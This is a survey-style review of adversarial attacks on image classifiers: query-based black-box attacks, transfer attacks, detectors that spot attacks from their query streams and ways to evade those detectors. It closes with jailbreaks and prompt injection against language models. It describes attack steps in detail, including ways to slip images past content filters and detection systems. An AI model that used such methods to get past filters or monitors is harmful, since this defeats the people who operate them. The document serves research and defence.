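A gradient estimate from 25 patterns is very poor but good enough, as a rough calculation shows. A 299 by 299 photograph has 268,203 values. If the true gradient has entries of similar size, the estimate gets the sign right for only about 50.4 percent of them, but that still moves about 2,000 more values in the right direction than in the wrong one. With the same 50 queries, finite differences would give the right direction for just 25 values, which is far less useful under an L∞ budget.

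The attack succeeded on 99.2 percent of 1,000 images against Inception-v3, with a randomly chosen target label for each image and ε = 0.05 (about 13/255). It took a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that it needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation methods, but they could not compare it directly with ZOO because ZOO minimises L2 distance.

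Many services return scores for only a few top classes, so the attacker may get no score for the target label. Ilyas and colleagues solved this problem by starting from a picture of the target class and gradually blending in the original image, while keeping the target label among the returned classes. When the model returned only its top label and that label's probability, the attack succeeded on 93.6 percent of images, with a median of 49,624 queries. They used the same method to make Google's Cloud Vision service label a photograph of skiers "dog".

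### Random squares

The cheapest of these attacks is Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, used random search, which means making a random change and keeping it only if it helps. For the L∞ norm, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour by the full ε, at random.
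2. Choose a square at a random position. Within it, set each colour's change to either +ε or −ε.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if it reduces the gap between the score of the true class and that of the best wrong class, and otherwise restore the previous version.
4. Repeat with smaller squares as the attack goes on, and stop when the label changes.

On a 224 by 224 photograph, the squares start about 50 pixels wide and shrink to about 3 by the end of a 10,000-query run. Each attempt uses one query.

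The square shape matters because image classifiers mostly use convolutional filters, which combine the pixels in a small square patch. For a given number of changed pixels, a square contains more complete patches than any other shape. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, a common image network. The attack took 401 queries on average when it changed scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, and 73 when it changed squares with one sign per colour.

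With ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack failed on at most 0.3 percent of images for each of three ImageNet networks. The average number of queries was between 31 and 197. On one network the median was 1 query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the successful attacks. These attacks were untargeted, which makes them much easier than the ones Ilyas and colleagues ran.

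A masked gradient can make a network look much more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits to resist L∞ changes. When L2 changes of up to 2.5 were allowed, PGD, which relies on gradients, left the network with 36.0 percent robust accuracy even after 100 random restarts. Square Attack, which only queries the model, reduced it to 2.4 percent in one run.

### Walking along the boundary

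If the model returns only a label, such as "ship", small changes to the image usually leave that label unchanged. An attacker who starts from the original image therefore can't tell whether a change helped until the image crosses the decision boundary.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which begins with an image that the model already labels wrongly. This can be random noise, or a picture of the target class if the attacker wants a particular label. The attack then moves the image towards the original while keeping the wrong label. At each step, the attacker moves the image in a random direction that keeps its distance from the original the same, and checks the label. If the label is still wrong, the attacker moves the image slightly closer to the original and checks again. The attacker undoes any move that restores the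 correct label.

The attack also adjusts its step sizes. Close up, the boundary looks flat, so about half of all small sideways moves should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary's curvature, and the attack shortens them. It ends when it can no longer get closer to the original input.

On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's final images were about as close to the originals as those from white-box attacks. Its median L2 distance works out at about 0.12, compared with 0.11 for DeepFool and 0.18 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. But it needed 1.2 million queries per image on average, while DeepFool needed 7 predictions and 37 gradients. Brendel and colleagues also found that defensive distillation, which had hidden the gradient from earlier attacks, made little difference to theirs because distillation leaves the labels unchanged.

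Ilyas and colleagues used labels differently. They added slight noise to an image 50 times, counted how often the target label appeared, and used the count in place of a probability. Each measurement therefore required 50 queries, and each gradient estimate required 2,500. The median attack took 2.7 million queries, and 90 percent of attacks succeeded.

### Estimating a direction from labels

The Boundary Attack wastes information, because it discards every move that fails. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made use of the failures. Their attack repeats three operations:

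- **Find the boundary.** Take the midpoint between the current wrongly labelled image and the original, query it, and keep halving the interval that contains the boundary.
- **Estimate the direction.** From that point, take B tiny steps in random directions u and query each one. Score a step +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct.
- **Jump.** Move away from the boundary in the estimated direction, halving the step until the label is wrong, and start again.

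The estimate is the average of the random directions multiplied by their scores:

v = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b,

where φ is the score and δ the length of the tiny step. The steps that scored +1 lean towards the wrong-label side of the boundary. Those that scored −1 lean the other way, and multiplying by −1 turns them round. In the average, the sideways parts mostly cancel and what remains points roughly at right angles to the boundary, which is the direction of the gradient. The attack uses 100 directions in the first round and more in later ones, as it needs greater precision.

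On 100 ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50, HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance from the originals of 2.30 after 5,000 queries and 0.84 after 20,000, compared with 31.95 and 2.71 for the Boundary Attack. On CIFAR-10 under the L∞ norm, HopSkipJump brought around 70 percent of the images within 8/255 of the originals in 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000. Targeted attacks on photographs remained difficult, with a median distance of 10.95 even after 20,000 queries.

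### Comparing the attacks

The table gives results from the original papers, all for ImageNet networks without defences.

| Attack | Answer needed | Network, images and goal | Norm and budget | Queries per image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Probabilities | Inception-v3, 150, untargeted | L2, no fixed budget (mean change 1.20) | At most 384,000 | 88.9% |
| NES | Probabilities | Inception-v3, 1,000, targeted | L∞, 0.05 | Median 11,550 | 99.2% |
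| NES, labels only | Top label | Inception-v3, 100, targeted | L∞, 0.05 | Median 2.7 million | 90% |
| Square Attack | Probabilities | Inception-v3, 1,000, untargeted | L∞, 0.05 | Mean 197, median 24 (limit 10,000) | 99.7% |
| Square Attack | Probabilities | Inception-v3, 1,000, untargeted | L2, 5 | Mean 1,100, median 385 (limit 10,000) | 92.9% |
| Boundary Attack | Top label | ResNet-50, 250, untargeted | L2, no fixed budget (median change about 0.12) | Mean 1.2 million, measured on 20 images | Not reported |
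| HopSkipJump | Top label | ResNet-50, 100, untargeted | L∞, 16/255 | 1,000 | About 50% |

Query counts fell enormously between 2017 and 2019, but the rows are hard to compare. Some attacks aimed for a particular label, while others accepted any wrong one. Some had a fixed budget, while the Boundary Attack kept reducing the change long after it had become invisible. Success rate means little for an attack that starts from an image the model already mislabels, which is better judged by how close it gets to the original image.

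Even on the same images, comparing average query counts can mislead if the averages leave out failures. Under the L2 norm on Inception-v3, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and a rival called SimBA averaged 651. These averages covered only successful attacks, and SimBA failed on 35.5 percent of the images while Square Attack failed on 7.1 percent, so Square Attack's average included many hard images that SimBA's did not. On the images where all the tested attacks succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

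Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a review of black-box attacks on image classifiers, argue that the wider literature has similar problems. They classify attackers by how detailed the model's answers are, whether the attacker can query interactively, and the amount and quality of the attacker's auxiliary data. This classification revealed stronger baselines, which cast doubt on some earlier claims to have the best method. It also revealed many combinations that researchers have barely studied and to which methods from well-studied settings don't easily transfer. For example, Ilyas and colleagues had to redesign their attack for a service that returns only a few top scores. Suya and colleagues add that progress on extracting a model, or recovering information about its training data, could make black-box attacks stronger.

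### What a query costs

Researchers count queries because an attacker spends money and time on them. Ilyas and colleagues cited Clarifai, an image-recognition company that charged $2.40 or more per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median targeted NES attack would cost about $22, and the label-only version about $6,500. Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues published HopSkipJump. At that rate, 20,000 queries take 11 minutes and 2.7 million take 25 hours. Neither the price nor the time would stop a determined attacker who needed only one image.

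Debenedetti and colleagues argue that a query the system flags as bad hurts the attacker more than one it lets through. For example, when someone tries to get a banned picture past a content filter, the filter's operator may suspend an account that repeatedly uploads pictures the filter flags, but has no reason to act on those it passes.

Counted by flagged queries, the attacks look harder to carry out. Square Attack starts from the banned picture and stops as soon as the filter passes it, so the filter flags every query except the last. At the ResNet-50 average of 73 queries, that is 72 flagged uploads. HopSkipJump's random steps from the boundary fall on both sides of it in roughly equal numbers, so the filter flags about half of them. The Boundary Attack is designed to keep its sideways moves near the same ratio, which means hundreds of thousands of flags over 1.2 million queries. An operator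 who suspends accounts after ten flags would stop most of these attacks, unless the attacker had many accounts.

### Detecting an attack from its queries

An attacker's queries can reveal an attack because they are nearly identical to each other, even if each looks harmless on its own. Stateful detection stores past queries and looks for groups of similar ones. Early versions tracked each account separately, so an attacker could avoid detection by using several accounts. Blacklight, a later system, compares each query with those from all accounts. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, divides them into short runs and computes a hash of each run, a code that changes completely if any value in the run changes. Two images that share many hashes are probably variants of the same picture.

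*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) found weaknesses in this approach. An attacker can change one value in every run just enough that it rounds differently, and then none of the codes match. Blacklight also raises false alarms on similar but harmless pictures, such as successive frames from a security camera.

Their own detector adds randomness to the rounding so that the attacker can't predict which changes will alter a code. For each group of similar queries, it then tracks the probability that the model gives to the first image's label over time. In camera footage this probability should fluctuate without a pattern, but in an attack it drifts, because each query builds on earlier answers. The detector checks for this drift with the Ljung-Box test, a standard statistical measure of whether successive values are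 related.

To test their detector, Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of each attack among thousands of harmless images, including camera frames. Averaged over five attacks on ImageNet, it caught all the attack queries (a rate of 1.00 after rounding), with a false positive rate of 6 percent. The Blacklight detector caught 91 percent at its recommended settings, with a false positive rate of 42 percent. When it was tuned to avoid false positives, it caught 54 percent.

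The 6 percent is ambiguous because the paper defines the false positive rate in two ways. If it is the share of harmless queries that the detector flags, 7,000 harmless images produce 420 false alarms. If it is the share of flags that are false, there are only about three false alarms for every 50 attack queries caught.

The detector's speed is a bigger problem. It needed about 45 queries on average to identify an attack on ImageNet, and it doesn't test for drift until it has at least 15 similar queries. Square Attack's median on ResNet-50 was 11 queries, so more than half of its successful attacks would have finished before the test began. Stateful detection is more promising against targeted and decision-based attacks, which need thousands of queries.

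Lee and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack called OARS, which probes a detector to learn how much random noise will evade it. On ImageNet, OARS succeeded against Blacklight on 35 percent of images when combined with HopSkipJump and 55 percent with the Boundary Attack. It never succeeded against the new detector's similarity check within 50,000 queries. This result is encouraging, but the test used only 20 images per dataset, and other researchers had designed OARS for earlier detectors. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, which suggests withholding judgement until someone tests an attack designed for this detector, including its test for drift.

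### Against strongly defended models

Most of these results come from networks trained without any defence. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested thirteen black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images against an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. With a perturbation budget of ε = 4/255, the strongest attack against the defended network was Square Attack, which succeeded on 16.06 percent of images. The paper reports a 79.04 percent success rate for Square Attack without the defence, but elsewhere it links a figure of 79 percent to a larger budget of 16/255, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

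Better defences reduced the success rate further. Against four of the most robust models on RobustBench, Square Attack succeeded on about 9 percent of images, and SignFlip, a decision-based attack, on less than 2 percent. Models that did better against AutoAttack generally did better against black-box attacks too, even though their developers had mainly prepared them for white-box ones. The improvement levelled off among the most robust models.

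An attack with a low success rate can miss many adversarial examples. AutoAttack succeeded on about 44 percent of images against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 26 to 28 percent against the four stronger models, so Square Attack missed roughly two thirds of the errors that an attacker with the weights could find. More queries can sometimes close the gap. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed Square Attack up to a million queries per image, in 50 runs of 20,000, against Mądry and colleagues' handwritten-digit network at ε = 0.3. It reduced robust accuracy to 88.25 percent, close to the 88.13 percent that the best white-box attack had reached.

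## Why does an attack made on one model often fool another?

Square Attack and HopSkipJump send every trial image to the target model. A transfer attack instead builds the adversarial example on a surrogate model whose gradients the attacker can compute, and sends the target only the finished image. It relies on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Against ordinary image classifiers, the best untargeted attacks now transfer almost every time. Targeted attacks transfer less often, and researchers still disagree about why either kind transfers.

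### A surrogate trained on the target's answers

Biggio and colleagues' surrogate for a PDF detector needed only 100 labelled files. An image classifier usually learns from tens of thousands of labelled pictures, which an attacker may not have. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, let the target supply the labels. Surrogates trained on random noise failed to learn, so they started from a few real images and grew the collection:

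1. Collect a small set, such as ten examples of each handwritten digit, and query the target for their labels.
2. Train the surrogate on these labelled images.
3. For each image, compute the gradient of the surrogate's score for the label the target gave. Change every pixel by 0.1 according to the gradient's sign, and add the result to the set as a new image.
4. Query the target for the new labels and train again.

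The third step concentrates queries where the surrogate's output changes fastest, which helps the surrogate trace the target's decision boundaries. Each round doubles the training set, so 100 digit images become 6,400 after six rounds.

Papernot and colleagues tried this on three commercial services that trained models on data customers uploaded. They uploaded a standard collection of handwritten digits, then attacked the resulting models with adversarial examples made by running the fast gradient sign method on their surrogates with ε = 0.3. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24 percent of the examples. With 800 queries and a simple linear surrogate, Amazon's model misclassified 96.19 percent and Google's 88.94 percent.

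The surrogates were not very accurate. The one behind the MetaMind result classified only 81 percent of ordinary digits correctly. Another, whose training began with 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, got 67 percent right, yet 79 percent of the adversarial examples made with it fooled MetaMind. An attacker needs a surrogate whose decision boundaries resemble the target's near the images being attacked, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to that.

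These were real services, but the models were small digit classifiers that the researchers had created in their own accounts. A change of 0.3 is also easy to see. Ilyas and colleagues point out that the Google product trained models on customers' own data, whereas Google had trained Cloud Vision, the service they attacked, on its own large collection.

An attack made on a surrogate can also work when the target's gradient is masked, because the surrogate's own gradient is intact. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on fast gradient sign examples with ε = 0.15 and then attacked it at ε = 0.3. The direct white-box attack fooled it on 10 percent of digits and the transfer attack on 39 percent, a pattern that Athalye and colleagues later listed as a symptom of gradient masking. After training at ε = 0.3, the two rates were 0.9 and 1.3 percent, so in that case the defence had done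 more than hide the gradient.

### Surrogates trained on public data

Collecting labels from the target takes many queries when the images are full-sized photographs. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) considered the number impractical for ImageNet. An attacker can avoid these queries by downloading networks that other people have trained on public data.

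In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) built adversarial examples on one ImageNet network and tried them on others, using five networks and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Untargeted examples succeeded 61 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the pair of networks. Targeted examples produced the intended label at most 4 percent of the time. The changes to the photographs were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 on the 0–255 scale. Changes below 2 still fooled the network they were built on but transferred poorly.

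The gap arises because a targeted example transfers only if the second network picks the same wrong label out of 1,000.

To close the gap, Liu and colleagues attacked several networks at once. A change that fools one network may exploit a quirk of that network, while a change that fools four probably exploits something they share. If Jᵢ(x') is the probability that network i gives the attacker's label, the ensemble attack looks for the image x' that minimises

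−log( α₁J₁(x') + α₂J₂(x') + … + α_kJ_k(x') ),

where the weights α add up to 1. Liu and colleagues built examples on four of the five networks and tested them on the fifth. Targeted success rose to between 11 percent (on GoogLeNet) and 46 percent (on ResNet-50), although the changes also grew to about 30. Untargeted success reached 94 to 100 percent with smaller changes than before, about 17.

They then submitted their images to Clarifai without knowing its training data, model or list of labels. Of the targeted examples built on a single network, 57 percent received labels unrelated to the picture, and 2 percent received labels close to the intended one. For the ensemble, the figures were 76 and 18 percent. A photograph of rose hips, altered towards "stupa", was labelled "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". The percentages are rough because the researchers judged by eye whether a label was close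 enough, but a label like "Buddha" for a rose hip is unlikely to be chance. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) later found that ensembles also help when the target was trained on a different dataset, such as one of birds or cars.

Some of Liu and colleagues' images did not fool all the networks in the ensemble used to create them. This can happen when an attack averages the networks' probabilities, because a network that gives the correct label a probability near one gives the attacker's label a probability near zero, and small changes to the image barely affect it. Dong and colleagues instead averaged the logits, which still change when the image changes slightly, and found that this worked better than averaging either probabilities or losses.

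### Overfitting the surrogate

A stronger white-box attack often transfers no better than a weaker one. Dong and colleagues built untargeted adversarial examples on Inception-v3 and tested them on a related network, Inception-v4. The one-step fast gradient sign method fooled Inception-v3 on 72.3 percent of images and Inception-v4 on 28.2 percent. The same method applied in many small steps fooled Inception-v3 on every image but Inception-v4 on only 22.8 percent.

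Their diagnosis was overfitting, the fault of a student who memorises the practice questions. The small steps follow every local bend in the surrogate's loss, and the target's loss bends in other places. They therefore added momentum, which lets each step depend on all the gradients so far:

gₖ₊₁ = μ·gₖ + ∇L(xₖ)/‖∇L(xₖ)‖₁, and xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α·sign(gₖ₊₁).

Dividing by the L1 norm, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, puts every step's gradient on the same scale. The constant μ sets how much of the previous running total to keep. Suppose μ = 1 and one pixel's scaled gradients over three steps are 3, −1 and 2. The ordinary attack raises the pixel, lowers it and raises it again. With momentum, the running totals are 3, 2 and 4, so the pixel goes up each time despite the brief reversal, which may be peculiar to the surrogate. Momentum raised the attack's success rate on Inception-v4 to 48.8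 percent, and the attack still fooled the surrogate on every image. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the momentum attack, used on an ensemble, took first place in both the targeted and untargeted attack tracks at NIPS 2017.

Input transformations reduce another form of overfitting, in which the perturbation works only at the exact size and position used on the surrogate. At each step, the attack in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) may shrink the image to a random size and pad it with zeros before computing the gradient. A perturbation that still works after many such changes relies less on any one arrangement of pixels. Rotating and flipping the image also worked, but resizing and padding gave the best transfer.

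*The Scissors Effect* (2026) found that transformations can make transfer worse when the surrogate is a robust model, and that resizing causes most of the harm. Researchers had come to treat transformations as helpful for any surrogate.

### More than a hundred attacks under the same conditions

By 2026 there were more than a hundred transfer attacks, but researchers had tested them on different models and compared them with different competing attacks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed these attacks and ran them under common settings. For most attacks the surrogate was ResNet-50, with 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a perturbation budget of ε = 16/255. That budget is four times the 4/255 that Djilani and colleagues used for query attacks on ImageNet, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

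The table shows success rates in percent for selected attacks. The mean covers seven undefended targets: three convolutional networks and four vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. It excludes the surrogate, which the review's averages include.

| Attack | Goal | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 (convolutional) | ViT (transformer) | Mean of seven targets | Adversarially trained target |
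|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | Untargeted | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 28.5 | 40.0 |
| The same in ten small steps | Untargeted | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 19.6 | 39.7 |
| With momentum | Untargeted | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 34.3 | 40.6 |
| With momentum, resizing and padding | Untargeted | 98.7 | 71.0 | 27.5 | 50.9 | 41.4 |
| OPS | Untargeted | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 96.5 | 60.9 |
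| Logit | Targeted | 57.2 | 22.8 | 2.4 | 14.6 | 0.1 |
| Everywhere | Targeted | 99.8 | 64.2 | 23.0 | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| L2T | Targeted | 100.0 | 80.5 | 41.5 | 77.6 | 0.2 |
| OPS | Targeted | 84.4 | 19.7 | 13.0 | 23.7 | 45.2 |

The first four rows repeat the history above, and each correction visibly changes the results. OPS, the strongest untargeted attack, combines many transformations with random changes to the adversarial example. Another successful group of attacks searches for flat regions of the surrogate's loss, where the loss stays high even if the image changes slightly. The idea is that a slightly different model is then likely to have a high loss too.

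Using an ensemble also still improved transfer. With momentum and ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, the attack fooled the four transformers on 23 percent of images on average. With four convolutional surrogates, it fooled them on 54 percent, even though the ensemble contained no transformer.

In the targeted tests, Logit raises the target label's logit for 300 steps. Everywhere attacks many small regions of the image to cover whichever parts a network relies on. L2T, which was designed for untargeted attacks, learns a combination of transformations as the attack runs. In Wang and colleagues' results, L2T did better than Everywhere against all seven undefended targets, though they name Everywhere the best targeted method based on transformations.

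For untargeted attacks, the last column probably overstates how often the attack itself fools the adversarially trained network. The review counts any wrong label as a success, and attacks of very different strength all score about 40 percent, most of which is probably the network's ordinary error rate on these images. Targeted attacks are a better test because a network seldom gives one particular wrong label by accident, and almost all of them scored near zero. The exception is OPS at 45.2 percent, which is strange because it did worse against every undefended target. That result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

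Wang and colleagues also found that several newer methods failed to beat older ones. AI-FGTM, for example, averaged 31.5 percent on the seven targets, below plain momentum. They blame unfair comparisons, since some papers left out strong earlier attacks and others compared a transformation attack only with weaker attacks of another type. Some researchers also tested images at a higher precision than image files allow. Saving a picture as a file, as a real attacker must, rounds every pixel value and can undo part of the perturbation.

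### What the tests let the attacker know

Even a fair comparison between attacks can exaggerate the danger from all of them. When researchers build examples on one ImageNet network (the surrogate) and try them on another (the target), both networks have usually learned from the same photographs and 1,000 labels. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) object that a real outsider would know neither. They list 18 published attacks, most of which were tested with a surrogate and target that shared both.

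To measure the difference, they collected about two million images from Flickr and Google searches and trained surrogates on a cleaned selection with 2, 14 or about 25 classes. They trained a separate network to produce perturbations that fooled the surrogates, and tested them on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. For comparison, they repeated the attack with surrogates trained on ImageNet itself.

| Surrogates in the ensemble | Drop in target accuracy, independent data (about 25 classes) | Drop in target accuracy, ImageNet data (1,000 classes) |
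|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, DenseNet and one ResNet | 53.9% | 57.8% |
| MobileNet, DenseNet and two VGGs | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MobileNet, DenseNet and two ResNets | 58.1% | 71.9% |

The shared knowledge added between 4 and 14 points. Not all of that increase comes from training on the same photographs, because the number of classes also changed, and that affects the result. With the first ensemble, surrogates trained on only two classes caused a drop of 33.6 percent. The experiment also used universal perturbations, which have to work on many images, so the gap could differ for attacks tailored to a single image.

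The criticism of how researchers run their tests is valid, but the correction it implies is moderate. Most of the effect remained when the attacker had different photographs and a fraction of the classes. Liu and colleagues' test on Clarifai had already met the stricter standard in 2016, and its targeted attacks succeeded less often than those in most benchmarks today.

### Non-robust features

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation accounts for transfer only if different models learn similar weights, so that one perturbation lines up with all of them. Liu and colleagues checked this on their ImageNet networks and found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles. The decision boundaries nevertheless lined up well, so the networks shared errors. For example, when Liu and colleagues moved one photograph of an anemone fish along VGG-16's gradient, the first wrong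 label from all three ResNets was "orange".

One explanation is that the shared errors come from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain many faint patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. They called these patterns non-robust features. People ignore them, but a network trained only to be accurate learns to use them because they improve its accuracy. On this account, an adversarial example works by adding the faint patterns of another class, and it transfers because any model trained on similar data should learn to use the same patterns.

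In their main experiment, they slightly perturbed each image in a training set until a trained network gave it a wrong label chosen at random, then relabelled the image to match. A picture of a frog might be labelled "truck", although a person would still see a frog. They then trained a new network on only these images. As Gorton and Lewis (2025) summarise the result in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, the new network behaves correctly on clean images. It can recognise real trucks, though almost every "truck" in its training set looked like something else.

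The visible content of the pictures had no connection with their labels, so the network must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned applied to real trucks. This is strong evidence that perturbations contain patterns also found in ordinary images, at least for the networks and attacks in the experiment.

### High-dimensional geometry

Another group of explanations attributes adversarial examples to the number of dimensions in the input. Gilmer and colleagues published an early one in 2018. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image produces copies about 55σ from the original, since √3,072 ≈ 55. If the network mislabels just 1 percent of these noisy copies, at least half of all the copies must lie within 2.33σ of the region of errors, whatever its shape.

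The 2.33 is Φ⁻¹(0.99), as in randomized smoothing. A flat boundary is again the extreme case, because any other shape brings the errors closer to the typical copy. A network can therefore be right 99 percent of the time under noise, yet a change about 24 times smaller than the noise can still cause an error.

This geometric argument predicts that every imperfect classifier in many dimensions will have adversarial examples, but it doesn't explain why two classifiers would have the same ones. If their errors were unrelated, transfer would be rare, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Explaining transfer therefore requires some further reason for the errors to coincide, such as similar training data.

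### Superposition

The most recent explanation concerns how networks store what they know. Many researchers think that a network represents a feature, such as "has wheels", as a direction in the space of its internal activations. A layer with 512 activations has room for only 512 directions at right angles. Superposition means that the network stores more features than that by letting the directions overlap slightly. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the value that the network reads for feature j as

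aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over every other feature i.

Here aⱼ is the true strength of feature j, and vⱼ·vᵢ is the overlap between the directions of features j and i. The sum is the interference, which stays small on ordinary images because most features are absent. An attacker can make it large by choosing an unusual combination of features. If 100 unrelated features each overlap with "truck" by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 raises the reading for "truck" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The arithmetic resembles the linear explanation, with overlapping features in place of pixels.

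On this account, attacks should transfer between two networks to the extent that their features overlap in the same way. Stevinson and colleagues tested this in very small networks that had to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. When some classes tended to occur together in the training data, networks with different random starting weights arranged their features more alike, and attacks transferred more often:

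- With unrelated inputs, the arrangements varied freely and 5 percent of attacks transferred.
- With classes that occurred in pairs, 33 percent transferred.
- With a pattern of co-occurrence across all classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98 percent transferred.

When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it stopped using superposition, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at all.

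The evidence from image classifiers is less direct, and the main transfer results come from the small networks. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last layer of vision transformers to force more overlap between classes, then compared each attack's side effects on other classes with those the overlaps predicted. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions, but only 0.16 when they had ten dimensions. Classes overlapped in similar ways across training runs, as the theory requires.

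Gorton and Lewis found signs that adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 use less superposition than the ordinary version, and that PGD examples activate 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the network's last stage. They measured superposition only by proxy, from how well a second network could separate the activations into features.

### What would tell them apart

The experiment with mislabelled images counts against geometry as a complete explanation. If adversarial examples were only accidental errors that lie nearby, training on them should teach a network nothing about real trucks. The result is consistent with both non-robust features and superposition, however. Gorton and Lewis argue that the perturbations activate interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right, which would also teach the new network something true.

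In the small networks, every input is real evidence for its class, so there are none of the faint patterns that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues describe. Adversarial examples appeared anyway, which shows that superposition is enough to cause them. Stevinson and colleagues add that it isn't necessary, and they regard their account as a complement to the others. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition might be the primary cause. The obvious test would be to reduce superposition in a full-sized classifier, keep its training data the same, and see whether attacks become weaker and transfer less, but Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing so.

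ResNet-50 and ViT differ greatly in design, and in the transfer benchmark the basic iterative attack carried over between them on only 7.5 percent of images. OPS reached 90.6 percent with the same surrogate and the same budget, so nearly every image had a perturbation that fooled both networks, but the early attacks were bad at finding it. Any explanation of transfer therefore has to account for weaknesses shared across very different architectures, and the explanations based on training data do this most easily.

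### From classifiers to vision-language models

If shared data or shared features cause transfer, it should extend to vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. Many of these models rely on contrastive learning, which trains a model to give a picture and its caption similar internal representations. In their review, Wang and colleagues attribute transfer between such models to these common representations. One attack they describe, VLATTACK, alters the image and the text together and fools vision-language models that were not used to build it.

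Transfer to current commercial models is harder to assess, because their makers keep the image-processing components and training data private and the benchmark tested none of them. The Clarifai attack also transferred to a commercial system with unknown data and labels, so it is plausible that perturbations built on open models transfer to current products to some extent. The success rate can't be inferred from that result, since these products were built a decade later on different principles. Targeted attacks had low success rates against defended classifiers, which suggests that making a commercial model give one particular false answer would be much harder than causing any error at all.

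## What changed when the targets became language models?

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes in text and writes more, and some versions also accept pictures or operate software. Many researchers who spent years attacking image classifiers now attack these models instead, mainly in two ways. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker places in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model acts for the attacker instead of the user.

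Much of the earlier work still applies to language models. Attacks still differ in whether the attacker can see the model's weights, those made for one model often work on another, and a defence still needs to be tested against attacks designed specifically to break it. But image research centred on small, measurable changes to the input, and an attack succeeded if the model misclassified the altered image. Attacks on language models have no real counterpart to either the measure or the test.

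### From pixels to tokens

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD works on images because an attacker can raise a pixel value from 120 to 122 and the loss changes roughly as the gradient predicts. An attacker can't make a similarly small change to a token such as "ship". They have to replace it with a different token, and the gradient at "ship" is a poor guide to how such a large change will affect the loss.

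Attacks on text have far fewer possibilities to search than attacks on images, so the number of possibilities isn't the main obstacle. Under a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ different images. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow only 10¹⁰⁰ texts. The image attacker still finds a good answer in twenty steps by following the gradient.

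The perturbation budget also loses its purpose, which was to stop an attacker from replacing an image of a ship with one of a frog. Developers want a model to refuse certain requests however the user words them, so a jailbreak doesn't have to stay close to any original text. The number of changed words would be a poor measure of closeness anyway, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewording can preserve it.

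### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. They warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, had seen slow progress on the easier problem of defending image models, where they helped to break thirteen defences.

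Attacks on language models are hard to define, partly because "harmful" has no formal meaning. If a model writes instructions for something dangerous, a reader without expertise often can't tell whether they would work. It is also unclear which attacks should count. A user who pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it gets harmful output but learns nothing new. Some researchers let the attacker retrain the model, which would make no sense against an image classifier because the attacker could train it to give wrong answers.

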